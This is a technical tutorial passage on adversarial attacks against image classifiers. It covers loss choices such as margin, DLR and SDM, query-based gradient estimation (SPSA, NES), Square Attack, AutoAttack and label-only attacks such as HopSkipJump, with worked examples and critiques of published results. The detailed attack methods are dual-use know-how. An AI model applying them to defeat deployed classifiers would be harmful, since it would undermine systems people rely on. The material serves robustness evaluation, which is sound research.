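
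### When the margin points the wrong way

The margin's gradient is the difference between two gradients, $\nabla_x z_{\max} - \nabla_x z_y$, where $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit among the wrong classes and $z_y$ is the correct class's logit. One of these gradients can be so much larger that it alone determines the attack's direction, even if that direction doesn't lead to an adversarial example. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) names this problem and illustrates it with a one-dimensional input.

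In a similar example, the gradient of the logit margin leads the attacker the wrong way. The attacker can move $x$ between −4 and 4, starting at 0. The wrong class's logit is $2 - x$. The true class's logit starts at 5 and falls at a rate of 3 as $x$ increases, but it levels off at 4 on the right and at 5.5 on the left. The margin, which is the wrong class's logit minus the true class's, has derivative $-1 + 3 = 2$ at the start, so the attacker moves right. The true class's logit stops falling at $x = 0.33$, where it still leads by 2.33, and moving further right lowers the margin. If the attacker moved left instead, the model would err once $x$ was below −3.5.

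*Imbalanced Gradients* proposes margin decomposition attacks, which follow the gradients of the margin loss's two terms separately. In the example, an attack that only raises the wrong class's logit moves left and succeeds. Cross-entropy can fail in the same way as the margin loss because it also combines the true class's gradient with those of the wrong classes.

DLR has an imbalance of its own. Differentiating it for a correctly classified image gives the following weights, with $D = z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}$:

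| Logit | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|
| True class | $-(z_{\pi_2} - z_{\pi_3})/D^2$ |
| Second-highest | $1/D$ |
| Third-highest | $-(z_y - z_{\pi_2})/D^2$ |

If the wrong classes have similar logits, the true class gets almost no weight. For the logits $(200, 1, 0)$, where the first class is the true one, the weights are −0.000025, 0.005 and −0.004975. The attack mostly raises the second logit relative to the third and does little to lower the first. Rescaling the logits doesn't help, because DLR is scale-invariant. The defense with fixed class points has logits of roughly this shape, so DLR would probably be a poor choice against it.

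The margin loss can also steer the attack toward a class it cannot reach. Suppose the true class has a logit of 5, class B has 4 and class C has 2. Within the budget, the attacker could raise B to 4.7 or C to 5.6 without changing the true class's logit. Only C can overtake the true class, but the margin loss has no gradient with respect to C's logit while B's is higher. A multi-targeted attack avoids this by running once for each wrong class and keeping the best result. It needs nine runs on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet, unless the attacker tries only the most promising classes.

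Croce and Hein provide a version of DLR for a chosen target class $t$:

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}.$$

The denominator includes the fourth-highest logit because the original denominator would equal the numerator if the target class had the third-highest logit. The loss would then be −1 however the attacker changed the input.

### Detectors add a second objective

A margin loss measures only whether the classifier is wrong. If the defense also includes a detector that rejects suspicious images, the attacker has to fool both, and maximizing the margin can make detection easier.

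One detector that Tramèr and colleagues studied adds random noise to an image and measures how far the logits shift towards other classes. PGD makes the wrong class win by an abnormally large margin, which the noise reduces. Attacks that look for the smallest possible change end just across the decision boundary, where noise easily restores the original label. The detector catches both kinds of attack, with a claimed detection rate of 71.4% at a budget of 8/255.

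Tramèr and colleagues replaced the margin with a target for the entire list of logits. They took a clean image $x_t$ from another class and minimized

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

so that the classifier's output looked like its output for an ordinary picture. This always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the images when it used one kind of noise and 10% when it used ten kinds. Averaging the same loss over random noise with EOT reduced detection to 0%.

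Another defense has one detector per class. The classifier picks a class, and that class's detector then accepts or rejects the image. The original attack used the margin loss until the classifier erred, and then raised the highest detector score among all the wrong classes. But only the predicted class's detector matters, so the attack could spend its budget on the wrong one. Tramèr and colleagues chose a target class $t$ in advance and used

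$$L = \begin{cases} z_t - \max_{i \ne t} z_i & \text{while this is below } \kappa \\ h_t(x') & \text{afterwards,} \end{cases}$$

where $h_t$ is the score from class $t$'s detector and $\kappa$ is a small positive number. The attack stops raising the margin once the classifier is safely wrong, and spends the rest of its effort on the one detector that counts. With 100 steps for each target class, it lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, with the detector set to reject 5% of clean images.

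### What newer objectives add

Even without saturation, cross-entropy can rank attacked images in the wrong order, because it depends only on the true class's probability. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example with two altered versions of one photograph:

| Version | True class | Best wrong class | Cross-entropy | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.3% | 20.2% | 1.196 | Right |
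| B | 34.7% | 57.5% | 1.057 | Wrong |

An attack guided by cross-entropy selects version A because it has the higher loss, but only version B is an adversarial example. In one comparison, PGD failed on 190 CIFAR-10 images where Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded, and PGD's failed versions had a higher loss on average than the other attack's successful ones.

Their method, sequential difference maximization (SDM), aims to maximize $P_\tau - P_y$, where $P_y$ is the true class's probability and $P_\tau$ is the highest probability of any wrong class. They argue that maximizing this difference directly tends to get stuck, so they divide the search into stages, each starting from the previous stage's result. The first stage only lowers $P_y$. For an image that the model still classifies correctly, stage $n$ then maximizes

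$$\frac{P_\tau - P_y}{P_\tau - P_{(n)} + \zeta},$$

where $P_{(n)}$ is the $n$-th highest probability and $\zeta = 10^{-10}$ prevents division by zero. In the second stage $P_{(2)}$ is $P_\tau$ itself, so the loss is the difference in probabilities multiplied by a constant. From the third stage on, it resembles DLR, but with probabilities in place of logits. It also pushes down the $n$-th class, which frees probability for the best wrong one. A 100-step attack runs through five stages of ten steps twice.

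Liu, Hu and colleagues tested SDM on networks with four kinds of adversarial training. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10 for a 34-layer network, with a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Standard (PGD) | MART | HAT | LOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.6% | 48.5% | 46.9% | 45.1% |
| APGD | 57.3% | 49.4% | 47.7% | 46.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 56.3% | 53.7% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| SDM | 58.8% | 54.4% | 52.9% | 51.0% |
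| AutoAttack | 58.7% | 55.1% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| AutoAttack with SDM in place of APGD | 59.0% | 55.4% | 53.8% | 51.8% |

SDM beats APGD by up to five points, but Carlini and Wagner's attack already closes most of that gap on three of the four networks. APGD's results are close to PGD's, which suggests that APGD used cross-entropy here. Much of SDM's apparent advance may therefore come from considering the highest-scoring wrong class at all, which the margin loss has done since 2016.

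AutoAttack is a more demanding comparison. Averaged over these four networks and four similar ones for CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, SDM alone had a success rate 0.25 percentage points lower than AutoAttack's, using 15–20% as much computation. Replacing APGD with SDM in AutoAttack raised the success rate by 0.41 points. On one large ImageNet model, AutoAttack took about 112 hours and succeeded on 70.5% of images, while SDM took about three hours and succeeded on 70.3%. SDM therefore uses much less computation, but on its own it doesn't show that these networks are much weaker than AutoAttack had already shown.

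The paper's own figures contradict its claim that SDM beat the other single attacks at every budget. On CIFAR-10, they show APGD slightly ahead at 16/255 and above, with 92.9% to SDM's 92.6% at 16/255.

SDM computes its losses from probabilities, so saturation affects it too. The derivative of $-P_y$ with respect to the true class's logit is $-P_y(1-P_y)$, and this becomes exactly zero once $P_y$ rounds to 1. Adversarially trained networks are usually much less confident than that, as the photograph in the example illustrates. Against the ballot readers, an attacker would have to divide the logits by a constant before using SDM, or start with the margin loss.

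## Estimating gradients from the model's outputs

An attacker can estimate a gradient without differentiating anything, by running the defended model on slightly different images and comparing the losses. Each run includes every rounding step, loop and random draw in the defense, so the attacker doesn't need a differentiable substitute for any of them. But the estimate requires many runs of the model, called queries.

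### One value at a time

The simplest method changes one color value at a time. Let $e_j$ be the image that is 1 at value $j$ and 0 elsewhere. The coordinate-wise finite difference is

$$\hat g_j = \frac{L(x+\delta e_j) - L(x-\delta e_j)}{2\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference step. Each value takes two queries, so a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values takes 6,144 queries per gradient, and 100 steps of PGD would take 614,400. A color photograph of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values and needs about 301,000 queries per gradient. Zeroth-order optimization (ZOO) reduces the cost of each step by updating only some of the values.

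### All values at once

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes every value at the same time. It draws a vector $v$ whose entries are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{L(x+\delta v) - L(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\, v.$$

If the loss is linear near $x$ with gradient $g$, the fraction equals $g \cdot v$, so the estimate for value $j$ is

$$v_j\,(g \cdot v) = g_j + \sum_{k \ne j} g_k v_k v_j.$$

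The sum is noise from the other values, but each of its terms is as likely to be positive as negative, so the estimate is correct on average. For example, if $g = (3, -1)$, the direction $(1, 1)$ gives the estimate $(2, 2)$ and the direction $(1, -1)$ gives $(4, -4)$. Their average is $(3, -1)$.

Natural evolution strategies (NES) draw the direction $u$ from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution instead. With $n$ directions, the estimate is

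$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L(x+\sigma u_i) - L(x-\sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\, u_i.$$

On average, this equals the exact gradient of a smoothed loss, $\mathbb{E}_u[L(x+\sigma u)]$, which has a gradient even where $L$ itself jumps.

### The attack step by step

Uesato and colleagues turned SPSA into an attack on the margin loss:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Draw $n$ random sign vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$.
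3. For each one, run the complete defended model on $x^t + \delta v_i$ and $x^t - \delta v_i$, and compute the estimate $\hat g_i$.
4. Average the $n$ estimates.
5. Move the image along the average to raise the loss, then project it back into the budget.
6. Stop when the best wrong class leads by more than 5 logits, or after 100 steps. Otherwise return to step 2.

They used 8,192 directions per step, a difference step of 0.01, and the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.01. The paper doesn't give the scale for the difference step or the learning rate, but they must be fractions of the pixel range, because on a scale of 0 to 255, 100 Adam steps of 0.01 would move a pixel by only about one brightness level. The difference step is therefore about 2.6 levels, which is more than the budget of 2 levels in their ImageNet tests. This is allowed because only the finished image has to lie within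 the budget, not the images the attacker uses to estimate the gradient.

An attack that runs for all 100 steps makes about 1.6 million queries per image. Many attacks finished in fewer than ten steps.

### How closely the estimate follows the gradient

For a locally linear loss and an image with $d$ values, the noise in one SPSA estimate has a total variance of $(d-1)\|g\|^2$, and averaging $n$ estimates divides this by $n$. The expected squared length of the average is therefore

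$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2 = \|g\|^2 + \frac{d-1}{n}\|g\|^2 = \|g\|^2\,\frac{n+d-1}{n}.$$

The average still has an expected product of $\|g\|^2$ with the true gradient, so the cosine of the angle between them is about

$$\frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\| \cdot \|g\|\sqrt{(n+d-1)/n}} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d-1}}.$$

These are the results for $d = 3{,}072$. The last column is for a value whose derivative has typical size.

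| Directions $n$ | Queries | Cosine with the true gradient | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 | 0.07 | 53% |
| 128 | 256 | 0.20 | 58% |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 0.50 | 72% |
| 3,072 | 6,144 | 0.71 | 84% |
| 8,192 | 16,384 | 0.85 | 95% |

With 6,144 queries, coordinate-wise differences would give the exact gradient of a linear loss, while SPSA's estimate only reaches a cosine similarity of 0.71 with that gradient. But SPSA lets the attacker act on a rough estimate much sooner. With 128 directions per estimate, the same 6,144 queries are enough for 24 steps. Each step raises the loss by about a fifth as much as an equally long step along the exact gradient, so if the loss stays linear, the 24 steps together raise it almost five times as much as one exact step.

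For Gaussian directions, the total variance is almost the same, at $(d+1)\|g\|^2$. Uesato and colleagues compared all three methods on 100 ImageNet photographs, attacking an undefended 50-layer network with a budget of 2 levels and up to 300 steps. The table shows the network's accuracy after each attack.

| Estimates per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
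| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The results of SPSA and NES never differed by more than one image. ZOO did much worse, but it ran without the shortcuts its designers used on ImageNet. At 256 estimates per step, it could estimate gradients for at most 76,800 input values in 300 steps, about half the values in a 224×224 color photograph.

The table also shows that an underpowered attack can make a model look robust. This network had no defense, yet it kept 29% accuracy under an SPSA attack that could make over 150,000 queries per image. Smaller images need far fewer queries. On CIFAR-10, SPSA reduced an undefended network to below 5% accuracy with 2,048 queries per image.

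### Why the difference step matters

A derivative gives the slope of the loss at a single point, while a finite difference measures how much the loss changes over a distance. The two can be very different when the loss surface is flat or jagged.

In 3-bit rounding, the levels are 0.143 apart. If the 3,072 values are evenly spread, a difference step of 0.01 puts about 14% of them, or 430, on different levels in the two queries. The loss then responds to changes in those 430 values, which are the ones the attacker can push across a threshold with a small move. With a step of 0.00001, fewer than one value per pair of queries crosses a threshold on average. About 65% of the pairs give two identical rounded images, so the estimate is zero, like the derivative.

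As an example of a jagged surface, suppose the loss along some direction is $a + 0.01\sin(1000a)$. Its average slope is 1, but the ripple makes its derivative vary between $-9$ and $11$.

| Difference step | Range of the estimated slope |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | About −9 to 11 |
| 0.01 | Within 0 to 2 |
| 0.1 | Within 0.9 to 1.1 |

With a step of size $\delta$, a ripple of height $h$ can shift the estimate by at most $h/\delta$, so a longer step reduces this error. A very short step reproduces the misleading derivative. It also makes rounding errors in the loss larger relative to the difference being measured.

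If the step is much longer than the budget, though, the estimate mostly describes images that the attacker isn't allowed to use. A step about the size of the budget is a sensible starting point. Uesato and colleagues also cite a proof that SPSA's randomness can lead it to the global optimum, but note that their attack doesn't exactly meet the proof's conditions.

### k-winners-take-all

One defense made the loss jagged on purpose. k-winners-take-all replaces the usual activation function with one that keeps the $k$ largest outputs in a layer and sets the rest to zero:

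$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If a layer's outputs are $(0.90, 0.50, 0.49, 0.10)$ and $k = 2$, the next layer receives $(0.90, 0.50, 0, 0)$. Raising the third output to 0.51 changes this to $(0.90, 0, 0.51, 0)$. A tiny change to the image can cause many such switches throughout the network. Tramèr and colleagues plotted how far the true class's logit was ahead as they changed the image by up to 0.1% of the pixel range. The lead stayed roughly constant, jumped, and then stayed roughly constant again. Backpropagation computes the slope of each plateau but doesn't capture the jumps between them.

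The defense's designers had reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255 for an adversarially trained network with $k$ set to 10% of each layer, and 13.1% for a normally trained one. They had tested it with gradient-based attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with adversarial examples generated on other networks. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

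They then estimated a smoothed gradient at each step from 20,000 random Gaussian perturbations of the image, arranged in opposite pairs. The standard deviation was 8/255, equal to the attack's perturbation budget. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0.16% for the adversarially trained network and 0% for the other network. Ordinary adversarial training keeps far higher accuracy, so adding k-winners-take-all had made the network less robust.

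The paper is inconsistent about what the attack averaged. The text describes finite differences, but the printed formula averages backpropagated gradients at the perturbed points. These differ when the loss has jumps. On a staircase function, the derivative is zero on every step, so the average of the derivatives is zero too, but loss differences still include the jumps. Swapping the average and the derivative, as EOT does, is valid only when there are no such jumps. The formula is probably a misprint, because it also divides by the standard deviation, which is needed for loss differences but not for gradients.

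This attack used about two million perturbed images for each image it attacked. The attacker knew all the weights and could have backpropagated with a tiny fraction of the computation, but the resulting gradients would have been of little use.

### Results on published defenses

Uesato and colleagues, who are often associated with SPSA, used it to break only two of the defenses they tested. For the others, they could differentiate the whole model.

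| Defense | Dataset and budget | Accuracy under an attack like the original one | Stronger attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 levels | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 levels | 36% | Gradients over fresh random draws | About 1% |
| Denoising network | ImageNet, 2 levels | 75% | PGD | 0% |
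| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

JPEG is the clearest demonstration, because the attack treated the encoder as a black box and still fooled the classifier on every image.

The PixelDefend figure is less precise. Each query runs the whole purifier, so Uesato and colleagues tested only 100 images, compared with 1,000 for the other defenses. The sampling error is about 6 points in either direction. They also used a faster version of the purifier that optimizes the image by gradient descent instead of going through it value by value. Even so, their 10% is close to the 9% left by BPDA. They warn that being slow gives a defense some protection, since a longer attack might find more adversarial examples.

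They also tested a detector that rejects images to which PixelCNN, the generative model behind PixelDefend, assigns a low probability. With a threshold that rejected 1% of clean images, it caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples. When the attack's loss also rewarded a high PixelCNN probability, the detector caught none of the examples. This attack also used PGD, because PixelCNN's probability is differentiable.

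### When SPSA does no better than PGD

If SPSA succeeds on many images where PGD failed, PGD was missing adversarial examples. The result is harder to interpret if SPSA does no better than PGD.

The adversarially trained network in the last table kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD. SPSA used 8,192 directions per step, which is enough to estimate the gradient well on images of this size. The two attacks reached similar final margins on almost all images. These results are fairly strong evidence that PGD's gradients were not misleading.

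Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used far fewer queries in a recent comparison, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*. They studied classifiers that use a function called a kernel to score an image by its similarity to stored training images. They found these classifiers more robust than normally trained neural networks, and used SPSA to check whether gradient masking explained the result. Two of their models, both trained on KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, are a support vector machine (SVM) and a model that approximates a kernel with 50,000 random wave functions of the image.

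| Budget | SVM, PGD | SVM, SPSA | Random waves, PGD | Random waves, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 89.9% | 90.3% | 87.2% | 77.1% |
| 8/255 | 82.9% | 88.3% | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 20/255 | 60.4% | 83.7% | 81.1% | 8.6% |
| 55/255 | 0.9% | 51.2% | 59.4% | 8.0% |

The random-wave model clearly masks its gradients. At 8/255, PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 54% of the images. Both models in the table use the Laplacian kernel. To approximate this kernel, the random-wave model must draw its waves' frequencies from a distribution with many extreme values, and Yadav and colleagues blame these extremes for the masking. A very fast wave can dominate the derivative while hardly affecting the loss over longer distances, like the ripple in the earlier example. Similar models based on the Gaussian kernel, which produces fewer extreme frequencies, did not show this masking.

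Yadav and colleagues found that SPSA was weaker than PGD on every other type of model they tested, and they conclude that those models don't mask their gradients. The evidence is limited, because they used only 16 directions per step, or 32 for one family of models. On a 784-value image, the resulting gradient estimate has a cosine of about 0.14 or 0.20 with the true gradient. At a budget of 55/255, SPSA failed on at least half of the images, although PGD found adversarial examples for nearly all of them. An attack that misses this many known adversarial examples could easily miss others that PGD also missed. SPSA did expose the random-wave model with the same settings, so it can detect severe masking, but it could miss milder cases.

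Their difference step was also short, at half the budget and never more than 0.001, or a quarter of a brightness level. A step this short probably matters little for kernel machines, whose outputs change smoothly with the image. But against a defense that rounds pixel values, most measurements would show no change.

**Random defenses** make SPSA weaker still, because the two queries in a pair may use different random draws. Suppose the loss varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference step is 0.01, and the gradient has length 5. The slope along a random sign vector is then typically about 5, but the random draws add an error of about

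$$\frac{\sqrt{2} \times 0.5}{2 \times 0.01} \approx 35.$$

With 8,192 directions on a CIFAR-10 image, this lowers the cosine from 0.85 to about 0.22. SPSA could therefore do worse than PGD because of measurement noise alone, even if PGD's gradients are poor. A white-box attacker can avoid most of this noise by running a private copy of the defense and using the same random draw for both queries in a pair, with a new draw for each pair. A longer difference step also helps.

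Before treating a failed SPSA attack as evidence of robustness, an evaluator can run it with the same settings against an undefended network with the same image size. If that network keeps some of its accuracy, as the ImageNet network did at 256 estimates per step, the attack is too weak to provide much evidence about the defense. The evaluator can then increase the number of directions and try several finite-difference step sizes until accuracy stops falling.

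Even an SPSA attack that uses many queries can fail for the same reason as PGD, because both usually maximize the same loss. For example, if cross-entropy has saturated, the two queries SPSA compares return the same value, so the estimated gradient is zero. On Feature Scatter, PGD and a gradient-free attack gave nearly the same result, but AutoAttack found many more adversarial examples. One of AutoAttack's components, Square Attack, uses random search instead of estimating a gradient.

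## Random search and attacks that use only the predicted label

In a random search, the attacker proposes a change to the image, runs the defended model once, and keeps the change if it brings the model closer to an error. Some attacks need even less information and use only the predicted label.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe a random search that needs only the model's score for each class. It tries to lower the true class's lead, $z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i$, which is the margin loss with its sign reversed. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, it works as follows:

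1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each color channel up or down by $\epsilon$ at random.
2. Pick a random position for a square patch with sides of $h$ pixels.
3. For each color channel, add either $2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ to every value in the patch, then project the image back into the budget.
4. Run the model. Keep the new image if the lead is lower than the lowest so far, and otherwise go back to the previous image.
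5. Stop if the model is wrong or the queries have run out. Otherwise return to step 2.

Suppose a value starts at 0.50 and the budget is 0.05. After the stripes, it is 0.45 or 0.55. Adding 0.10 gives 0.55 or 0.65, and after the projection both are 0.55, so the value stays at the edge of the budget.

The patches shrink over time, much as a gradient attack reduces its step size. On ImageNet, the first patches are 50×50 squares, which cover 5% of a 224×224 image. When the attack is allowed 10,000 queries, the patch area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries, so the last patches are 3×3.

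### Why square patches suit convolutional networks

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Each filter multiplies the pixels under it by fixed weights and adds up the results, so its output can change most when the attacker has changed every pixel it covers. If the attacker may change 36 pixels and the filter is 3×3, the filter fits entirely inside a 6×6 square in 16 positions, a 4×9 rectangle in 14 and a 3×12 rectangle in 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that squares maximize this number.

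The proof concerns the largest change that is possible, not the change that actually occurs. If a filter's weights add up to zero, as in an edge detector, a patch with a uniform change affects it only along the patch's border. Their experiment is better evidence. They attacked an undefended 50-layer ImageNet network with a budget of 0.05, and every version of the attack fooled it on every image:

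| Changed pixels | Signs within a color channel | Starting change | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | Same | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | Same | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | Same | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | Same | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

On another network, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone were usually enough. These counts are far below SPSA's, but the budget of 0.05 allowed changes of about 13 brightness levels, while SPSA's ImageNet tests allowed only 2.

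### Results on masked gradients

Random search, like SPSA with a long difference step, works better than PGD when the loss surface is flat or jagged. The table gives robust accuracy for networks with masked gradients. During training, clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of different images, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits.

| Network | Budget | PGD, one run | PGD, best of many runs | Square Attack, one run |
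|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training for $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$, 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% (100 runs) | 16.7% |
| The same network | $\ell_2$, 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% (100 runs) | 2.4% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | $\ell_\infty$, 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% (10,000 runs) | 6.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | $\ell_\infty$, 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% (10,000 runs) | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | $\ell_\infty$, 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% (100 runs) | 7.2% |

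Square Attack used at most 20,000 queries per image. PGD eventually did better on two of the networks, so their gradients were of some use, but PGD failed from most starting points.

The attack also helps against networks without obvious masking. On an MNIST network trained with TRADES, it lowered the best known robust accuracy from 93.33% to 92.58%. This took 50 runs of 20,000 queries, or up to a million queries per image.

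### Its role in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein made Square Attack one of the four parts of AutoAttack:

| Attack | What it optimizes | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | Cross-entropy | 100 steps |
| APGD | DLR loss for a chosen class | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| FAB | The smallest change that reaches a chosen class | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Square Attack | The true class's lead | 5,000 queries |

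APGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Because AutoAttack's settings are fixed, researchers can't weaken the test by tuning it badly. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases they found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. For 13 models, the difference was more than ten points. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard listed AutoAttack results for over 120 defenses, alongside the best known accuracy for each.

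Three of the four attacks in AutoAttack need gradients. If a defense removes gradients entirely, its AutoAttack score depends on the fourth, a random search with 5,000 queries. That is a quarter of the number Andriushchenko and colleagues used against logit pairing. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimal test rather than a final one.

### Working from labels alone

An attacker who sees only the predicted label learns nothing from a change that leaves the label the same, and small changes to a correctly classified image rarely alter its label. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the model already misclassifies, however different it looks from the original, and move it closer.

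Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, a random walk that uses only the model's predicted label. It usually starts from pure noise. Each step moves a short distance in a random direction without getting farther from the original input, then moves slightly towards it. The attack keeps the result if the model is still wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong labels is nearly flat, about half of the random moves should stay misclassified, so the attack shortens them when fewer do.

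The Boundary Attack defeats defensive distillation, which made FGSM fail by saturating the softmax. On MNIST, fooling the distilled network took perturbations only about 8% longer than fooling an ordinary one, and on CIFAR-10 about 50% longer. But the attack is slow. On a 50-layer ImageNet network, it ran the model 1.2 million times per image, compared with 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

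Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the rejected moves as well, because they show which way the boundary faces:

1. Start from a misclassified image, such as the original blended with enough noise.
2. Bisect the line between this image and the original. Query the midpoint, keep the half whose ends have different labels, and repeat until the image is just on the wrong side of the boundary.
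3. Draw $B$ random directions $u_b$ of length 1 and query the model a tiny distance $\delta$ along each. Let $\phi_b$ be $+1$ if the model is wrong there and $-1$ if it is right, and estimate the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it, as
$$\hat n = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi_b\, u_b.$$
4. Move along $\hat n$, deeper into the misclassified region, halving the step until the model is wrong at the new point.
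5. Return to step 2.

Unlike the random walk, this attack estimates a gradient direction, but only from labels. If the boundary is flat and the image lies exactly on it, the cosine between $\hat n$ and the true normal is about $1/\sqrt{1 + \pi d/(2B)}$ for an image with $d$ values.

| Image | Values $d$ | Cosine with 100 queries | Cosine with 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
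| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | 150,528 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Seeing only labels is a surprisingly small handicap at this step. With 100 queries on a CIFAR-10 image, SPSA would reach a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the true gradient. It needs two queries per direction to measure a change in the loss, while at the boundary one query is enough to tell whether a direction leads to an error. Image size matters much more. With labels alone, reaching a cosine of 0.5 takes about 1,600 queries on CIFAR-10 and 79,000 on ImageNet.

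The measured results follow the same pattern. These are median $\ell_2$ distances from the original image when any wrong label will do, except in the last row, where the attacker needs a particular wrong class:

| Dataset and attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
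| ImageNet, Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, HopSkipJump, chosen class | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

On ImageNet, HopSkipJump was still improving after 25,000 queries, so a test that stops earlier overstates the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Later attacks try to use fewer queries to locate the boundary. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions without measuring the exact distance to the boundary along either. It tests both at the same distance, chosen so that only one is likely to fool the model. The paper reports that ADBA clearly outperformed four earlier label-only attacks on six ImageNet models.

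### Preprocessing hides the boundary

Gradient-free attacks can run against any preprocessor, but preprocessing can make them less effective. If a system shrinks or rounds its input, many different queries become the same image before they reach the classifier, and the attacker learns nothing from the repeats. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) measured the effect on an ImageNet classifier in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*. The table gives the mean $\ell_2$ length of HopSkipJump's perturbations when any wrong label counts as a success, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

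| Preprocessor | Attack ignores it | Attack uses it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resizing, 1,024 to 224, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resizing, 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

Nearest-pixel resizing keeps one pixel in about 21 and ignores the rest. An attack that changes every pixel equally needs a perturbation $1024/224 \approx 4.6$ times as long, which matches the measured increase from 3.6 to 16.5.

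For cropping and resizing, the informed attack sends only images that the preprocessor leaves unchanged, such as pictures that are already 224 pixels wide. This is the same idea as searching among a purifier's fixed points. Once it has an adversarial image $x'_m$ at the small size, it computes the smallest change to the original photograph $x$ that resizing turns into $x'_m$. Resizing is linear, so if $M$ is its matrix and $M^{+}$ the pseudo-inverse, the answer is

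$$x' = x + M^{+}(x'_m - Mx).$$

Rounding and JPEG need a different method because their outputs are discrete. The attacker first applies the preprocessor to the query points, then estimates the normal from the differences that remain, and passes the estimate back through a differentiable version of the preprocessor. With this method, the classifier was easier to fool with rounding or JPEG than with no preprocessor, probably because they enlarge small changes that cross a threshold. Sitawarin and colleagues' claim that informed attacks recover their full strength clearly does not hold for neural compression.

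An outside attacker first has to find out which preprocessor the system uses. The attacker finds two images that differ by one brightness level in one pixel but get different labels, which takes about 40 queries. For each candidate preprocessor, the attacker then makes changes to both images that the candidate would erase. If each image keeps its label through repeated trials, the system probably uses that preprocessor. On public models, this took about 52 queries for cropping, 70 for JPEG quality and 632 for an arbitrary resizing.

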